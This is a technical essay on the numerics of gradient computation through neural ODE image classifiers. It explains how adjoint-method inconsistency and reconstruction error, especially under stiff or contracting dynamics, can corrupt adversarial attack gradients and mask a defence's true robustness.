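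This is the adjoint equation. We fix its solution by setting $a(T) = dL/dz(T)$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the final state. Then $a(T)^\top\delta(T)$ is the first-order change in the loss. Since $a(t)^\top\delta(t)$ is constant in time, $a(0)^\top\delta(0)$ equals the same change, so $a(0)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the starting state $z(0)$.

Kidger states the result for an $f$ that is continuously differentiable in the state, which excludes ReLU networks. This rarely matters in practice, because a ReLU network's output has kinks but no jumps, and a trajectory that crosses the kinks only at isolated times still has a well-defined gradient.

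In one dimension the adjoint equation has an explicit solution,

$$a(0) = a(T)\,\exp\!\Big(\int_0^T J(z(t))\,dt\Big).$$

Take $f(z) = -z^2$ with $z(0) = 1$ and $T = 0.75$, and let the loss be the final state, so that $a(T) = 1$. The exact trajectory is $z(t) = 1/(1+t)$, the Jacobian along it is $-2/(1+t)$, and the formula gives $a(0) = 1/1.75^2 \approx 0.327$. The exponential is positive, so in an exact one-dimensional flow, raising the starting state always raises the final state. This may not hold for a numerical solver with long steps, as the same example shows below.

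### The algorithm

The adjoint equation contains $J(z(t))$, so solving it requires the state at every time between 0 and $T$. Chen and colleagues avoid storing those states by computing them a second time. For an attack, the procedure is:

1. Run the deployed model forward, keep the final state $z_N$ and discard the other states.
2. Backpropagate through the loss and the final linear layer to get $a(T)$.
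3. Starting from the pair $(z_N, a(T))$, integrate $dz/dt = f(z,t)$ and $da/dt = -J(z)^\top a$ together from $T$ back to 0.
4. Discard the recovered starting state and backpropagate $a(0)$ through the feature extractor.

Each evaluation in the third step takes one forward pass through $f$ and one backward pass for the product $J^\top a$. Training also needs a third equation, which accumulates the gradient with respect to the weights. Chen and colleagues stack all three unknowns into one vector and solve for them in a single solver call. An attacker can omit the third equation, because neither $z$ nor $a$ depends on the weight gradient.

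Whether an attack uses this algorithm depends on which library function the code calls. *GRADSOLVE* (Spurio Mancini, 2026) compares the current tools. The PyTorch library torchdiffeq, released by Chen and colleagues, can either backpropagate through the solver or solve the adjoint equation with `odeint_adjoint`. The solver in JAX's experimental module also solves the adjoint equation. Diffrax, another JAX library, differentiates the accepted steps by default. An attack that reuses a defender's training code also uses its gradient method, which the defender may have chosen to save memory during training.

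### Two separate errors

The gradient from this procedure can differ from the gradient of the deployed model for two reasons. The first is inconsistency: a discretised adjoint equation is not in general the derivative of the discretised forward equation, even if the backward pass has the exact states of the forward pass. The second is reconstruction error. The backward solve recovers states that differ from those of the forward pass, so it evaluates the Jacobian at the wrong states.

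Shu and colleagues point out that checkpointing addresses the error from reconstructing states, but removing the inconsistency requires either differentiating the discrete scheme or using a matched pair of forward and adjoint schemes. An attacker who stores all the forward states and then solves the adjoint equation with an off-the-shelf solver therefore removes only the reconstruction error. The same is true of the interpolated adjoints that Kidger describes, which save the state at selected times and interpolate between them.

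### Inconsistency

With Euler's method, the inconsistency is that the adjoint method evaluates the Jacobian at $z_{n+1}$ instead of $z_n$. Gholami, Keutzer and Biros (2019), in *ANODE*, show this with a single step of size 1, where the adjoint method uses $J(z_1)$ in place of $J(z_0)$. They compare it to backpropagating through a network after replacing its input with its output. The error occurs even though $z_1$ is stored from the forward pass rather than reconstructed.

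For $f(z) = -z^2$, the adjoint method can give a gradient with the wrong sign. One Euler step of 0.75 takes $z_0 = 1$ to $z_1 = 0.25$. The deployed map is $z_0 - 0.75\,z_0^2$, and its derivative at 1 is $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$. The adjoint method evaluates the Jacobian at 0.25 instead of 1 and gets $1 - 0.375 = 0.625$. Solving the adjoint equation perfectly would also give the wrong sign, because the ideal derivative is 0.327.

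Suppose an attacker wants to raise the final state and may change the starting state by at most 0.05. The adjoint gradient is positive, so the attack increases the starting state from 1 to 1.05, but this lowers the final state from 0.25 to 0.223. Decreasing the starting state to 0.95 would have raised the final state to 0.273. More iterations of PGD don't help, because the adjoint gradient is still positive at 1.05 and the attack stays there. If the predicted class changed at 0.26, an evaluator would record this input as robust when it is not.

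The sign flips because the deployed map rises until $z_0 = 0.667$ and then falls, which the exact flow cannot do. In one dimension, an Euler step reverses the order of nearby states whenever $hJ$ is below $-1$, and here it is $-1.5$. This reversal is not obvious from the forward pass, because the solution stays bounded and a model trained with such a solver may still classify well.

The three derivatives get closer to one another as the number of steps increases. In the table, "stored states" means an Euler solution of the adjoint equation that uses the true forward states, and "recovered states" means the full adjoint method.

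| Euler steps | Deployed model | Adjoint, stored states | Adjoint, recovered states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.500 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.133 | 0.341 | 0.370 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.320 | 0.343 |
| 8 | 0.291 | 0.321 | 0.335 |

At two steps the sign is already right, though the adjoint value is nearly three times too large. PGD would still work perfectly on this one-dimensional problem because it doesn't use the gradient's magnitude. In an image classifier, however, the error varies from pixel to pixel, so the gradient can have the wrong sign at some pixels and only the wrong magnitude at others. The table shows that at two steps, inconsistency accounts for 0.208 of the gap and reconstruction error for another 0.029.

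Zhang and Zhao (2022), in *A Memory-Efficient Neural Ordinary Differential Equation Framework Based on High-Level Adjoint Differentiation*, bound the inconsistency of one Euler step. If both methods enter the step with the same $a_{n+1}$, their results differ by at most

$$h^2\,\big\|H f(z_n)\big\|\,\big\|a_{n+1}\big\| ,$$

where $H$ holds the second derivatives of $f$ at a point between $z_n$ and $z_{n+1}$. In the one-step example $h^2 = 0.5625$, $H = -2$ and $f = -1$, so the bound is 1.125, exactly the distance from −0.5 to 0.625. If $f$ is linear, $H$ is zero and the inconsistency disappears. An attacker should therefore worry about it when the Jacobian changes noticeably within a single step, as it can in models that take a few long steps.

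Gholami and colleagues correctly state that the gap between the two gradients is proportional to the step size $h$, but then conclude that it "can become quite large for small time step sizes". This is a slip, because a gap proportional to $h$ shrinks as $h$ does. The claim also appears in their abstract, and Shu and colleagues quote it from there.

Sanz-Serna confirmed the shrinkage numerically on a second problem, a predator-prey model that starts with 15 prey and 10 predators. The quantity of interest is how much one extra prey animal at time 0 changes the number of prey at time 1, and its true value is about −0.1786. Sanz-Serna applied Euler's rule to the state and adjoint equations.

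| Step size | Derivative of the Euler solve | Euler solution of the adjoint equation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2497 | −0.1070 | 0.1427 |
| 0.05 | −0.2135 | −0.1401 | 0.0734 |
| 0.025 | −0.1959 | −0.1588 | 0.0371 |

Halving the step size halves the gap between the adjoint estimate and the derivative of the solve. The exact derivative lies between them, so at a step of 0.1 the adjoint estimate is closer to the exact derivative than to the derivative of the solve, which is more than twice as large.

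Higher-order solvers reduce the inconsistency. If both equations are solved with a method of order $p$, the adjoint solution and the derivative of the solve each differ from the ideal gradient by at most an amount proportional to $h^p$, and so does each from the other. For a deployed model that runs RK4 with short steps, the inconsistency is unlikely to flip the signs of many gradient components. With adaptive solvers, the two passes also use different steps, and Onken and Ruthotto warn that the gradient may then be inaccurate unless the tolerance is small enough.

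### Reconstruction error

The linear equation $dz/dt = kz$ is the easiest place to see how well a solver can retrace its own steps. One step of size $h$ with a Runge–Kutta method multiplies the state by a polynomial $R(x)$, where $x = hk$. For Euler's method, $R(x) = 1 + x$. For Heun's method, a second-order scheme that averages the slopes at the start and the estimated end of the step, $R(x) = 1 + x + x^2/2$. For RK4, $R(x) = 1 + x + x^2/2 + x^3/6 + x^4/24$. A step backwards has size $-h$ and multiplies the state by $R(-x)$. A step forward and back multiplies it by $R(x)R(-x)$, which would equal 1 if the solver retraced its path exactly.

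The next table gives this product. Its last two columns show the relative errors of the final state and the recovered starting state for $k = -1$, $T = 1$ and ten steps of 0.1.

| Method | $R(x)R(-x)$ | Error at $T$ | Error back at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | $1 - x^2$ | 5.2% | 9.6% |
| Heun | $1 + x^4/4$ | 0.18% | 0.025% |
| RK4 | $1 + x^6/72 + x^8/576$ | 0.00009% | 0.00001% |

Euler's method roughly doubles its error on the way back, while Heun's method and RK4 return to the starting point more accurately than they reached the end point. A method of order $p$ makes a relative error of about $c\,x^{p+1}$ in a forward step and $c\,(-x)^{p+1}$ in the matching backward step. These errors add when $p$ is odd, as for Euler, and cancel when $p$ is even, as for Heun and RK4, leaving only smaller terms. Halving the step size therefore divides the reconstruction error by 8 for Heun and by 32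 for RK4, compared with 4 and 16 for the forward errors.

Dopri5 has order 5, so its forward and backward errors add, but they are tiny. For one step forward and an equal step back, the product of the two growth factors is about $1 + x^6/1800$. An adaptive solver usually takes different steps on the way back, so the errors may not cancel even for an even-order method.

Gholami and colleagues give the same calculation for a ReLU block, $z_1 = z_0 + a\max(0, z_0)$ with a constant $a$. For a positive $z_0$, reversing the sign of the update gives $(1 - a^2) z_0$ instead of $z_0$. The factor $1 - a^2$ is Euler's $1 - x^2$ with $x = a$.

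All of this assumes that $x$ is small. Under strong decay, the backward solve amplifies errors exponentially, so it can fail completely to reconstruct the forward trajectory even when the forward solve is accurate.

A reconstruction error affects the gradient only through the Jacobian. In the linear example, $J = k$ everywhere, so a wrong state leaves $a(0)$ unchanged. With $f(z) = -z^2$ and two Euler steps, the backward pass recovers the middle state as 0.564 instead of 0.625, which changes the gradient from 0.341 to 0.370. If $f$ is built only from linear layers and ReLU units, its Jacobian changes only when a unit's input crosses zero, so reconstruction errors too small to cause a crossing have no effect. In a wide convolutional layer, many units may have inputs close enough to zero for small errors to cause one.

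### The ACA paper's error theorem

The best-known analysis of reconstruction error is in *Adaptive Checkpoint Adjoint Method for Gradient Estimation in Neural ODE* (2020), an earlier paper by the group that developed MALI. In it, Zhuang, Dvornek and colleagues propose ACA, which saves the accepted states and step sizes of the forward pass and differentiates those steps. To motivate ACA, they prove a theorem about how far the starting state recovered by the adjoint method lies from the true one.

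Let $h^{p+1} l_k$ be the error that the solver makes in step $k$, and let $M_k$ be the derivative of the final state with respect to the state at time $t_k$. Their leading term for the error in the recovered starting state is

$$\sum_k h^{p+1}\big(M_k + (-1)^{p+1} M_k^{-1}\big)\, l_k .$$

They argue that, for even $p$, every bracket is zero only if every $M_k$ is the identity matrix, in which case the model has learned nothing. They conclude that the adjoint method always has an error of this size.

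The direct calculation above contradicts this for Heun's method and RK4. The discrepancy comes from two mistakes in how the theorem adds up the errors. First, the term $M_k l_k$ is the forward error at time $T$, and the theorem doesn't propagate it back to 0, where it can be compared with the starting state. Second, the theorem propagates the backward solve's errors over the wrong interval. The error made while re-solving step $k$ must be propagated from $t_k$ to 0, but $M_k^{-1}$ propagates from $T$ to $t_k$.

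With both corrections, the two errors of step $k$ arise in the same place and cover the same distance, so they share one factor. If $P_k$ is the derivative of the starting state with respect to the state at $t_k$, the leading term becomes

$$\sum_k h^{p+1}\big(1 + (-1)^{p+1}\big)\,P_k\, l_k ,$$

which is zero for every even-order method and doubles the error for every odd-order one, for nonlinear as well as linear dynamics.

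For example, for Heun's method with $k = -1$, $T = 1$ and $h = 0.1$, the published formula predicts a reconstruction error of about −0.13%, but the actual error is +0.025%. The formula also predicts that halving the step size divides the error by 4, but halving it actually divides the error by 8. Zhuang and colleagues are still right that the recovered state is generally inexact, because the smaller terms do not cancel. But the theorem overstates the error at small step sizes for an even-order solver with equal steps in both directions.

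### What the toy test measures

Zhuang and colleagues also measured gradient errors directly. They took $dz/dt = kz$ with the loss $L = z(T)^2$, for which the exact gradient is

$$\frac{dL}{dz_0} = 2 z_0\, e^{2kT}.$$

They then computed it with the adjoint method, with ACA and with what they call the naive method, which backpropagates through everything an adaptive solver does, including its search for an acceptable step size. All three used Dopri5 with a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. ACA had the smallest error at every end time $T$ they plotted, and they say this agrees with their analysis.

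However, the test cannot show the effect of reconstruction error, because the Jacobian is the constant $k$ and the recovered state never enters the equation for $a$. If the forward and backward solves used the same time grid, each step of the adjoint solve would multiply $a$ by $R(hk)$, as backpropagation does, and all three methods would return the same number. The differences that Zhuang and colleagues plotted must therefore come from the step sizes, which are selected separately for the adjoint solve and whose selection is differentiated in the naive method.

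They also compared every method with the exact solution. Because the forward solve has its own error, even a perfect gradient of the deployed model would have shown a nonzero error.

The training experiments in this literature also fail to separate the two errors. Gholami and colleagues replaced blocks of two convolutional networks, SqueezeNext and ResNet-18, with ODE blocks and trained them on CIFAR-10. With Euler's method, the adjoint gradient led to lower accuracy than backpropagation through the solver. With an adaptive Runge–Kutta solver, training with the adjoint gradient diverged in the first epoch. In a block that takes one Euler step, inconsistency would account for the whole discrepancy, since the adjoint needs no recovered state. In a block that takes several, both errors are present, and the accuracy curves can't show which one caused the worse results.

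Zhuang and colleagues trained an ODE version of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs and reached an error rate of about 5% with ACA, compared with about 10% for the adjoint method. The naive method also ended at about 10%, although it neither solves an adjoint equation nor reconstructs states. The runs also used different settings. ACA used the Heun–Euler solver at a tolerance of $10^{-2}$, while the other two used Dopri5 at $10^{-5}$, and the naive method used batches a quarter of the size. The result supports using ACA for training, but it is poor evidence about the size of either adjoint error. The adjoint gradient that failed Onken and Ruthotto's test at iteration 24 doesn't establish the size of either error, because that run also re-solved the states backwards and chose the steps for the backward solve separately.

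### Runge–Kutta pairs that agree

Some combinations of solvers eliminate the inconsistency. The derivation of the adjoint equation relied on the inner product $a^\top\delta$ staying constant. Sanz-Serna shows that if the numerical scheme also keeps this product constant, the discretised adjoint gives the exact derivative of the discretised forward pass.

Write a Runge–Kutta method with weights $b_i$, which average the slopes at the end of a step, and coefficients $a_{ij}$, which determine how much slope $j$ contributes to the input of evaluation $i$. The method preserves all such products if

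$$b_i a_{ij} + b_j a_{ji} = b_i b_j \quad\text{for all } i, j .$$

Numerical analysts call these methods symplectic. An attacker who applies one to both equations, reusing the states and intermediate values from the forward pass, gets the deployed model's gradient up to rounding error. The simplest example is the implicit midpoint rule, which evaluates $f$ halfway between the old state and the new one. Running it backwards with the same step sizes recovers the forward states exactly, so it has no reconstruction error either. Symplectic methods take more computation because no explicit Runge–Kutta method is symplectic. The midpoint rule has to solve a nonlinear equation involving $f$ at every step, and the gradient and recovered states are only as accurate as that solution.

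Gholami and colleagues suggest second-order Runge–Kutta as another scheme for which the two approaches coincide, but the explicit version gives only approximate agreement. For one Heun step of 0.75 on $f(z) = -z^2$, the derivative of the step is 0.344, while Heun's method applied to the adjoint equation gives 0.476, even with the correct states. The calculations differ only because backpropagation evaluates one of the Jacobians at Heun's preliminary estimate of the new state, while the adjoint solve evaluates it at the new state itself. The gap shrinks in proportion to $h^2$ and disappears for linear $f$.

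Explicit solvers can still have a matching partner. If no weight is zero, the adjoint equation needs the same weights and times as the forward solve but different coefficients,

$$A_{ij} = b_j - \frac{b_j\, a_{ji}}{b_i} .$$

For Euler's method this gives $A_{11} = 1$, and the adjoint step becomes the backpropagation recursion, with the Jacobian evaluated at the start of the step. Sanz-Serna proves that backpropagating through any Runge–Kutta solve with nonzero weights is equivalent to integrating the adjoint equation with exactly these coefficients. In the predator–prey example, solving the adjoint equation with this partner scheme reproduced the derivative of the Euler solve at all three step sizes.

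Sanz-Serna credits Hager with first finding these coefficients, in work on optimal control. Hager also studied how accurately the combined scheme approximates the ideal gradient. The approximation can be less accurate than the forward solve, but not for explicit fourth-order methods with positive weights, so backpropagating through RK4 also approximates the ideal gradient to fourth order. *Discrete Mechanics and Optimal Control* (2008) contains a similar result for symplectic schemes that treat two parts of the state with different coefficients. If the weights are positive, the matching adjoint scheme has the same order as the forward one.

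The formula for $A_{ij}$ divides by $b_i$, so it fails for Dopri5, whose second slope has weight zero. Sanz-Serna constructs a more elaborate partner scheme for such methods. An attacker does not need to program it, since backpropagating through Dopri5's accepted steps performs the same calculation automatically.

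## Stiff and contracting dynamics

The reconstruction errors in the earlier examples were small because the state decayed slowly relative to the length of the solve. In neural ODE classifiers, the state can decay much faster, and some defences train the classifier to make it do so. The backward solve can then completely fail to retrace the forward trajectory, even when the forward solve is accurate enough to classify images correctly.

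### Decay forwards is growth backwards

Take $dz/dt = kz$ with a negative $k$. Running forwards for a time $T$ shrinks the gap between two nearby states by a factor of $e^{|k|T}$, so running backwards widens it by the same factor. If the forward solver ends at a distance $d$ from the exact final state, even a perfect backward solve lands $d\,e^{|k|T}$ away from the true start. Kim, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Stiff Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, give the total error at time 0 as

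$$e^{|k|T}\,\epsilon_f + \epsilon_b ,$$

where $\epsilon_f$ is the error of the forward solve and $\epsilon_b$ the error that the backward solve adds. At $|k|T = 10$ the factor is about 22,000, and at 20 it is about 485 million, so an error of $10^{-8}$ in the final state becomes an error of 4.9 in the recovered start. A tighter tolerance helps little. Cutting the forward error tenfold makes up for an increase of only 2.3 in $|k|T$.

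For solvers with fixed steps, the growth factors $R(hk)$ of a forward step and $R(-hk)$ of a backward step show the same thing.

| Method | $hk$ | Forward factor | Backward factor | Starting value after ten steps out and ten back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Heun | −1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 9.3 times too large |
| RK4 | −1 | 0.375 | 2.708 | 1.17 times too large |
| RK4 | −2 | 0.333 | 7 | 4,784 times too large |

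RK4 is stable forwards at $hk = -2$, and each step shrinks the state to a third of its size. After ten steps, a starting value of 1 has become $1.7\times10^{-5}$, while the exact value is $2\times10^{-9}$. That error is too small to affect a classification, but ten backward steps multiply it by $7^{10}$, or about 282 million. Euler's method at $hk = -1$ sends every starting value to exactly zero in one step, so the starting value cannot be recovered from the final state. The cancellation that lets Heun's method and RK4 recover earlier states so accurately works only when $hk$ is small.

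Rounding can also make the initial state unrecoverable. Suppose the state decays towards 1 instead of 0, so the computer stores the final state as 1 plus a tiny remainder. If the initial state is one unit away from 1, rounding removes the remainder once $|k|T$ exceeds about 17 in single precision or about 37 in double precision. Beyond that point, no backward solver, however accurate, can recover the initial state.

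### ANODE's reversal experiments

Gholami and colleagues solved several equations forward and then backward, and measured the relative error in the recovered starting state. For $dz/dt = -100z$ over one unit of time, they report that solving both directions to within 1% takes about 200,000 steps. With −10,000 in place of −100, they found the equation impossible to reverse in double precision. This holds for every solver, because $e^{-10{,}000}$ is smaller than any positive number double precision can represent, so the computer stores the final state as zero.

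But the step count depends heavily on the solver. Gholami and colleagues give this count for both explicit and implicit schemes, but it fits only low-order ones. By the error formulas, Euler's method needs about 500,000 steps and RK4 only about 300. RK4 needs so few partly because the state decays to zero, and floating-point numbers keep their relative precision as they shrink. If the state decayed towards 1 instead, double precision would lose the initial state no matter how many steps the solver took.

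Gholami and colleagues also tested equations closer to neural networks. For the ReLU equation $dz/dt = -\max(0, 10z)$, MATLAB's adaptive solver `ode45` recovered the initial value to within 1% in 11 steps and to single precision in 211. They then tried $dz/dt = \max(0, Wz)$, where $W$ is an $n \times n$ matrix of random Gaussian weights whose norm grows as $\sqrt n$. With $n = 100$, reversing this equation to single precision took 10,000 steps. Scaling $W$ to keep its norm from growing with $n$ made the reversal feasible.

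Gholami and colleagues sent an MNIST digit through a block with one random $3\times3$ convolution and solved the block backwards. The recovered image looked nothing like the original, whether the block used ReLU, leaky ReLU, Softplus or no activation, and an adaptive Runge–Kutta solver did not prevent this. Zhuang and colleagues saw similar mismatches with `ode45` at its default settings, both for a random convolution and for the van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test equation. Gholami and colleagues point out that a $3\times3$ convolution can act as a discrete Laplace operator, which blurs an image by diffusion. Blurring removes fine detail fastest, so the backward solve amplifies errors in fine detail the most.

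The convolutions and the matrix $W$ had random weights, and a trained network may be easier to reverse. The experiments also measured the recovered state rather than the gradient, which can be correct even when the state is wrong.

### When a wrong state gives a wrong gradient

In the backward solve, strong decay makes the state unstable but not the adjoint variable $a$, which shrinks from $T$ to 0 along with any errors in it. In a linear system, where the Jacobian is constant, the recovered state does not affect $a$. In the RK4 example with $hk = -2$, an adjoint solve on the same time grid gives $a(0) = (1/3)^{10}\,a(T)$, which is exactly the gradient of the deployed model, even though the recovered initial state is 4,784 times too large.

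In a nonlinear system, the error can reverse the sign of a gradient component. Consider a state with two parts,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -20u, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u^2,$$

with $u(0) = 1$, $T = 1$ and the loss $L = v(1)$. The exact gradient with respect to $u(0)$ is $u(0)/20 = 0.05$. By time 1, $u$ has fallen to about $2\times10^{-9}$. If the forward solver's error in $u(1)$ is $-10^{-8}$, well inside a typical tolerance, the backward solve arrives at $u(0) = -3.85$. The adjoint gradient is then $-3.85/20 = -0.19$, so PGD would lower $u(0)$ and reduce the loss it should increase. The error does so much damage because it is largest near time 0, where $u$ contributes most to the gradient. The gradient with respect to $v(0)$ is still correct at 1, so a sign-based attack would move one coordinate the right way and the other the wrong way. With the true values of $u$ stored, the adjoint equation gives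 0.05.

Kim and colleagues found the same problem in Robertson's equations, a standard stiff test case with three reacting chemicals. After a forward and a backward solve with CVODE, an established implicit solver, the error was 72% at a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, 38% at $10^{-7}$ and 5% at $10^{-8}$. Reducing it to 0.1% required a tolerance below $10^{-10}$, which is beyond single precision. When they added the adjoint equations, the solver aborted near the start of the backward pass at every tolerance from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-14}$.

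They traced the failure to an entry of the Jacobian that multiplies one concentration by $6\times10^7$. An error of about $10^{-10}$ in that concentration ruined the gradient. They were computing weight gradients, but the same entry appears in the equation for $a$, which an attacker needs. Interpolating between stored states and automatically differentiating the solver both avoid reversing the state. Both methods worked at a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ and agreed to at least three decimal places. *Physics-Informed Neural ODEs with Scale-Aware Residuals for Learning Stiff Biophysical Dynamics* likewise attributes the failure of its nerve-cell model to solving backwards through stiff voltage spikes.

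An attacker cannot always predict this failure from the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at one moment. Rosso, Ruthotto and Sargsyan (2025) point out in *Weight-Parameterization in Continuous Time Deep Neural Networks for Surrogate Modeling* that eigenvalues are a sufficient guide only when the dynamics are linear and do not change with time. In general, the failure depends on the derivative of $z(T)$ with respect to $z(0)$ over the whole solve. If this derivative shrinks some direction by a factor of $10^8$, the backward solve stretches errors in that direction by the same factor. Rosso and colleagues note that recomputing the states forwards from stored checkpoints avoids the problem, because every recomputation runs in the stable direction.

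### Defences that train for contraction

Strong decay can help a defender because it brings nearby trajectories closer together, so the ODE block shrinks the effect of a perturbation before it reaches the final layer. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea in a defence called SODEF. SODEF places an ODE block between a feature extractor and a fixed final layer, and trains the block so that the features of each image lie near a stable equilibrium, a resting point to which nearby states return.

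SODEF's training problem has three constraints on $f$ at the starting features $z(0)$, each averaged over the data:

- the length of $f(z(0))$ is small, so the state starts almost at rest;
- every diagonal entry of the Jacobian is negative;
- every diagonal entry is larger in absolute value than the other entries of its row combined.

If a matrix satisfies the last two conditions, all its eigenvalues have negative real parts. Kang and colleagues enforce the constraints by adding penalties to the training loss. The penalties on the Jacobian are exponential functions that keep falling, though more and more slowly, as the diagonal entries become more negative, so training always favors faster decay. In their plots, all eigenvalues of the trained SODEF block have negative real parts, while many eigenvalues of an ordinary neural ODE have positive real parts.

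The mathematics above implies that this training creates the conditions in which backward reconstruction fails. Over SODEF's usual time of $T = 5$, backward integration amplifies errors by a factor of 148 in a direction that decays at rate 1, and by 485 million in one that decays at rate 4. Since $f$ is a nonlinear network, its Jacobian can change along the wrongly recovered trajectory. An attack that uses the adjoint method may therefore get worse gradients the better the defence achieves its aim. This is an inference from the mathematics; Kang and colleagues did not measure it. The size of the gradient error depends on the learned decay rates and on how quickly the Jacobian changes from state to state. The same reasoning applies to other defences that train for contraction, including the contractivity regulariser for convolutional neural ODEs.

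Contraction can also make a model more robust, so when an adjoint attack fails, the reason may be that few adversarial examples exist or that the backward solve produced a useless gradient. Kang and colleagues built their models on torchdiffeq, so an evaluator who reuses their code should check whether the attack uses the adjoint method or backpropagates through the solver.

Kang and colleagues tested for gradient masking by transferring adversarial examples to SODEF from two networks without an ODE block. Attacking SODEF directly worked better. However, this test used a version of SODEF with linear dynamics $f(z) = -CC^\top z$, where $C$ is a trained matrix. The Jacobian of these dynamics is constant, so reconstruction errors cannot affect the gradient, and the test cannot show whether they do in the nonlinear model. On the nonlinear version, transferred PGD examples were more effective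 than the direct attack, and Kang and colleagues mention gradient masking as a possible reason.

### Correct but tiny gradients

Contraction also shrinks the true gradient. In the linear example $a(0) = e^{-|k|T}a(T)$, so at $|k|T = 20$ the gradient with respect to the input is about two billionths of the gradient with respect to the output. Storing every state does not change this, because the exact derivative is that small. *The Vanishing Gradient Problem for Stiff Neural Differential Equations* (Fronk and Petzold, 2025) makes a similar point about training. The exact solution's sensitivity to its decay rate vanishes exponentially as the decay gets faster. With most of the stiff solvers the paper examines, the sensitivity vanishes only in proportion to $1/(hk)^2$.

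A tiny gradient does not prove that a model is robust. Take $dz/dt = z - z^3$, which pulls positive states towards 1 and negative ones towards −1, and let the sign of $z(5)$ decide the class. At $z(0) = 0.5$, the derivative of the final state with respect to the initial state is 0.00036. By linear extrapolation, the initial state would have to change by about 2,750 to bring the final state to zero, but a change of 0.5 is enough. The derivative grows as the initial state approaches the boundary between the classes, and reaches 26 at $z(0) = 0.01$. Because the derivative is positive everywhere, PGD with the correct gradient moves steadily towards the boundary.

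The adjoint method is much less reliable on this example. The exact final state is 0.99993. If the solver's result is too low by $10^{-4}$, the backward solve gives an initial state of 0.34 instead of 0.5, and the gradient has the right sign but is three times too large. If the result is too high by $10^{-4}$, it lies above 1, and the backward solution diverges to infinity before it reaches time 0.

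An attacker can do something about a gradient that is correct but tiny:

- **Rescaling.** The adjoint equation is linear in $a$, as is each step of backpropagation, so multiplying the loss by a million multiplies the gradient by a million and leaves its direction unchanged. Sign-based PGD needs this only if the gradient would otherwise round to zero. For $\ell_2$ attacks, the attacker should also check the code that divides by the gradient's length. Some implementations add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and this can almost eliminate the step when the gradient is smaller than the constant.
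- **Higher precision.** Half precision rounds numbers below about $10^{-8}$ to zero, while single precision is accurate down to about $10^{-38}$ and double precision to about $10^{-308}$. The attacker can compute the gradient in double precision and then confirm each success on the deployed model at its own precision.
- **A loss based on logits.** A margin loss keeps a confident classifier from shrinking the gradient before it even enters the ODE block, but it doesn't undo the shrinkage inside the block.

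None of these remedies fixes a wrong gradient. In the example with $u$ and $v$, rescaling increases the magnitude of −0.19 but keeps it negative, and a margin loss leaves the error in the recovered state unchanged. Higher precision reduces rounding errors, but reducing the errors from the solver's finite steps also requires a tighter tolerance.

Wrong gradients and tiny gradients can produce the same symptoms. On CIFAR-10, Kang and colleagues found that the gradient-free Square Attack beat all of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks on SODEF once $T$ reached 8. This is a symptom of masking, but either fault could have caused it. An attacker can tell them apart by recomputing the gradient with stored states instead of reconstructed ones, because a change in the gradient's direction means that reconstruction caused the error.

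### Gradients through implicit solvers

Strong decay also forces explicit solvers to take many steps when the rest of the state changes slowly, because the fastest direction limits the step size even after the motion along it has died out. *Training Stiff Neural Ordinary Differential Equations with Implicit Single-Step Methods* (Fronk and Petzold, 2024) reports that, on a stiff van der Pol oscillator, an explicit Runge–Kutta method needed 422,442 time points and almost three million evaluations of $f$, while the implicit method Radau IIA needed 857 points and 7,123 evaluations. Tightening the tolerance to rescue an adjoint attack can therefore require much more computation. *Proximal Implicit ODE Solvers for Accelerating Learning Neural ODEs* (2022) reports that the number of evaluations rose very rapidly as the tolerance tightened, in both the forward and adjoint solves of a graph node classification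 model.

An implicit solver defines each new state by an equation. The simplest is backward Euler,

$$z_{n+1} = z_n + h f(z_{n+1}),$$

which the solver usually handles with Newton's method, an iteration that solves a linear system each time. The attacker could backpropagate through all the iterations, but Zhang, Liu and Maulik (2024), in *Semi-Implicit Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, note that the memory this takes grows with the number of iterations and is often prohibitive.

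Differentiating the equation itself is cheaper. A small change $dz_n$ leads to a change $dz_{n+1}$ that satisfies $(I - hJ(z_{n+1}))\,dz_{n+1} = dz_n$, so the backward recursion is

$$\big(I - hJ(z_{n+1})\big)^{\top} a_n = a_{n+1}.$$

Each step takes one linear solve and needs only the state Newton's method converged to. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes the same calculation for equilibrium networks, whose output is the solution of an equation, and notes that the conditioning of the matrix limits the gradient's precision.

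The result is the gradient of the deployed model only if both the forward iteration and the backward linear solve have converged. *JFB* (2021), a paper on training such networks, warns that an adjoint equation solved too loosely may not even give a descent direction. For an attacker, this means the loss may not rise. According to Kim and colleagues, iterative linear solvers converge slowly on stiff problems, and the number of operations in a direct solve grows as the cube of the number of state variables. That is on the order of $10^{10}$ operations per step for a state the size of a CIFAR-10 image, but a negligible number for the ten-dimensional features in one version of SODEF.

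Exact gradients through implicit solvers work on very stiff problems. Zhang and Zhao used them to train a neural ODE on Robertson's equations, the system on which Kim and colleagues' backward solve aborted.

With long steps, an implicit solver's gradient can be very different from the ideal one. On the linear test equation, the derivative of one step with respect to its input is the growth factor $R(x)$. Fronk and Petzold list these factors for common stiff solvers, and at $hk = -10$ they have the following values:

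| Method | $R(x)$ | Value at $x = -10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | $e^x$ | 0.000045 |
| Backward Euler | $1/(1-x)$ | 0.091 |
| Trapezoid rule | $(2+x)/(2-x)$ | −0.667 |
| Radau, order 3 | $(6+2x)/(6-4x+x^2)$ | −0.096 |
| Radau, order 5 | $(60+24x+3x^2)/(60-36x+9x^2-x^3)$ | 0.052 |

All four solvers are stable here, but each shrinks a perturbation far less than the exact solution, and two reverse its sign. A model that contracts strongly in theory may therefore contract only weakly when deployed with long steps. An attacker who solves the adjoint equation accurately gets a tiny positive factor, but the factor for the deployed trapezoid step is large and negative.

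Fronk and Petzold prove that the derivative of $R$ vanishes as the decay becomes faster, for every solver that never amplifies a decaying solution. That derivative determines how the output depends on the decay rate, which matters for training. The attacker's gradient instead depends on $R$ itself, which approaches −1 for the trapezoid rule, so the theorem does not imply that input gradients vanish.

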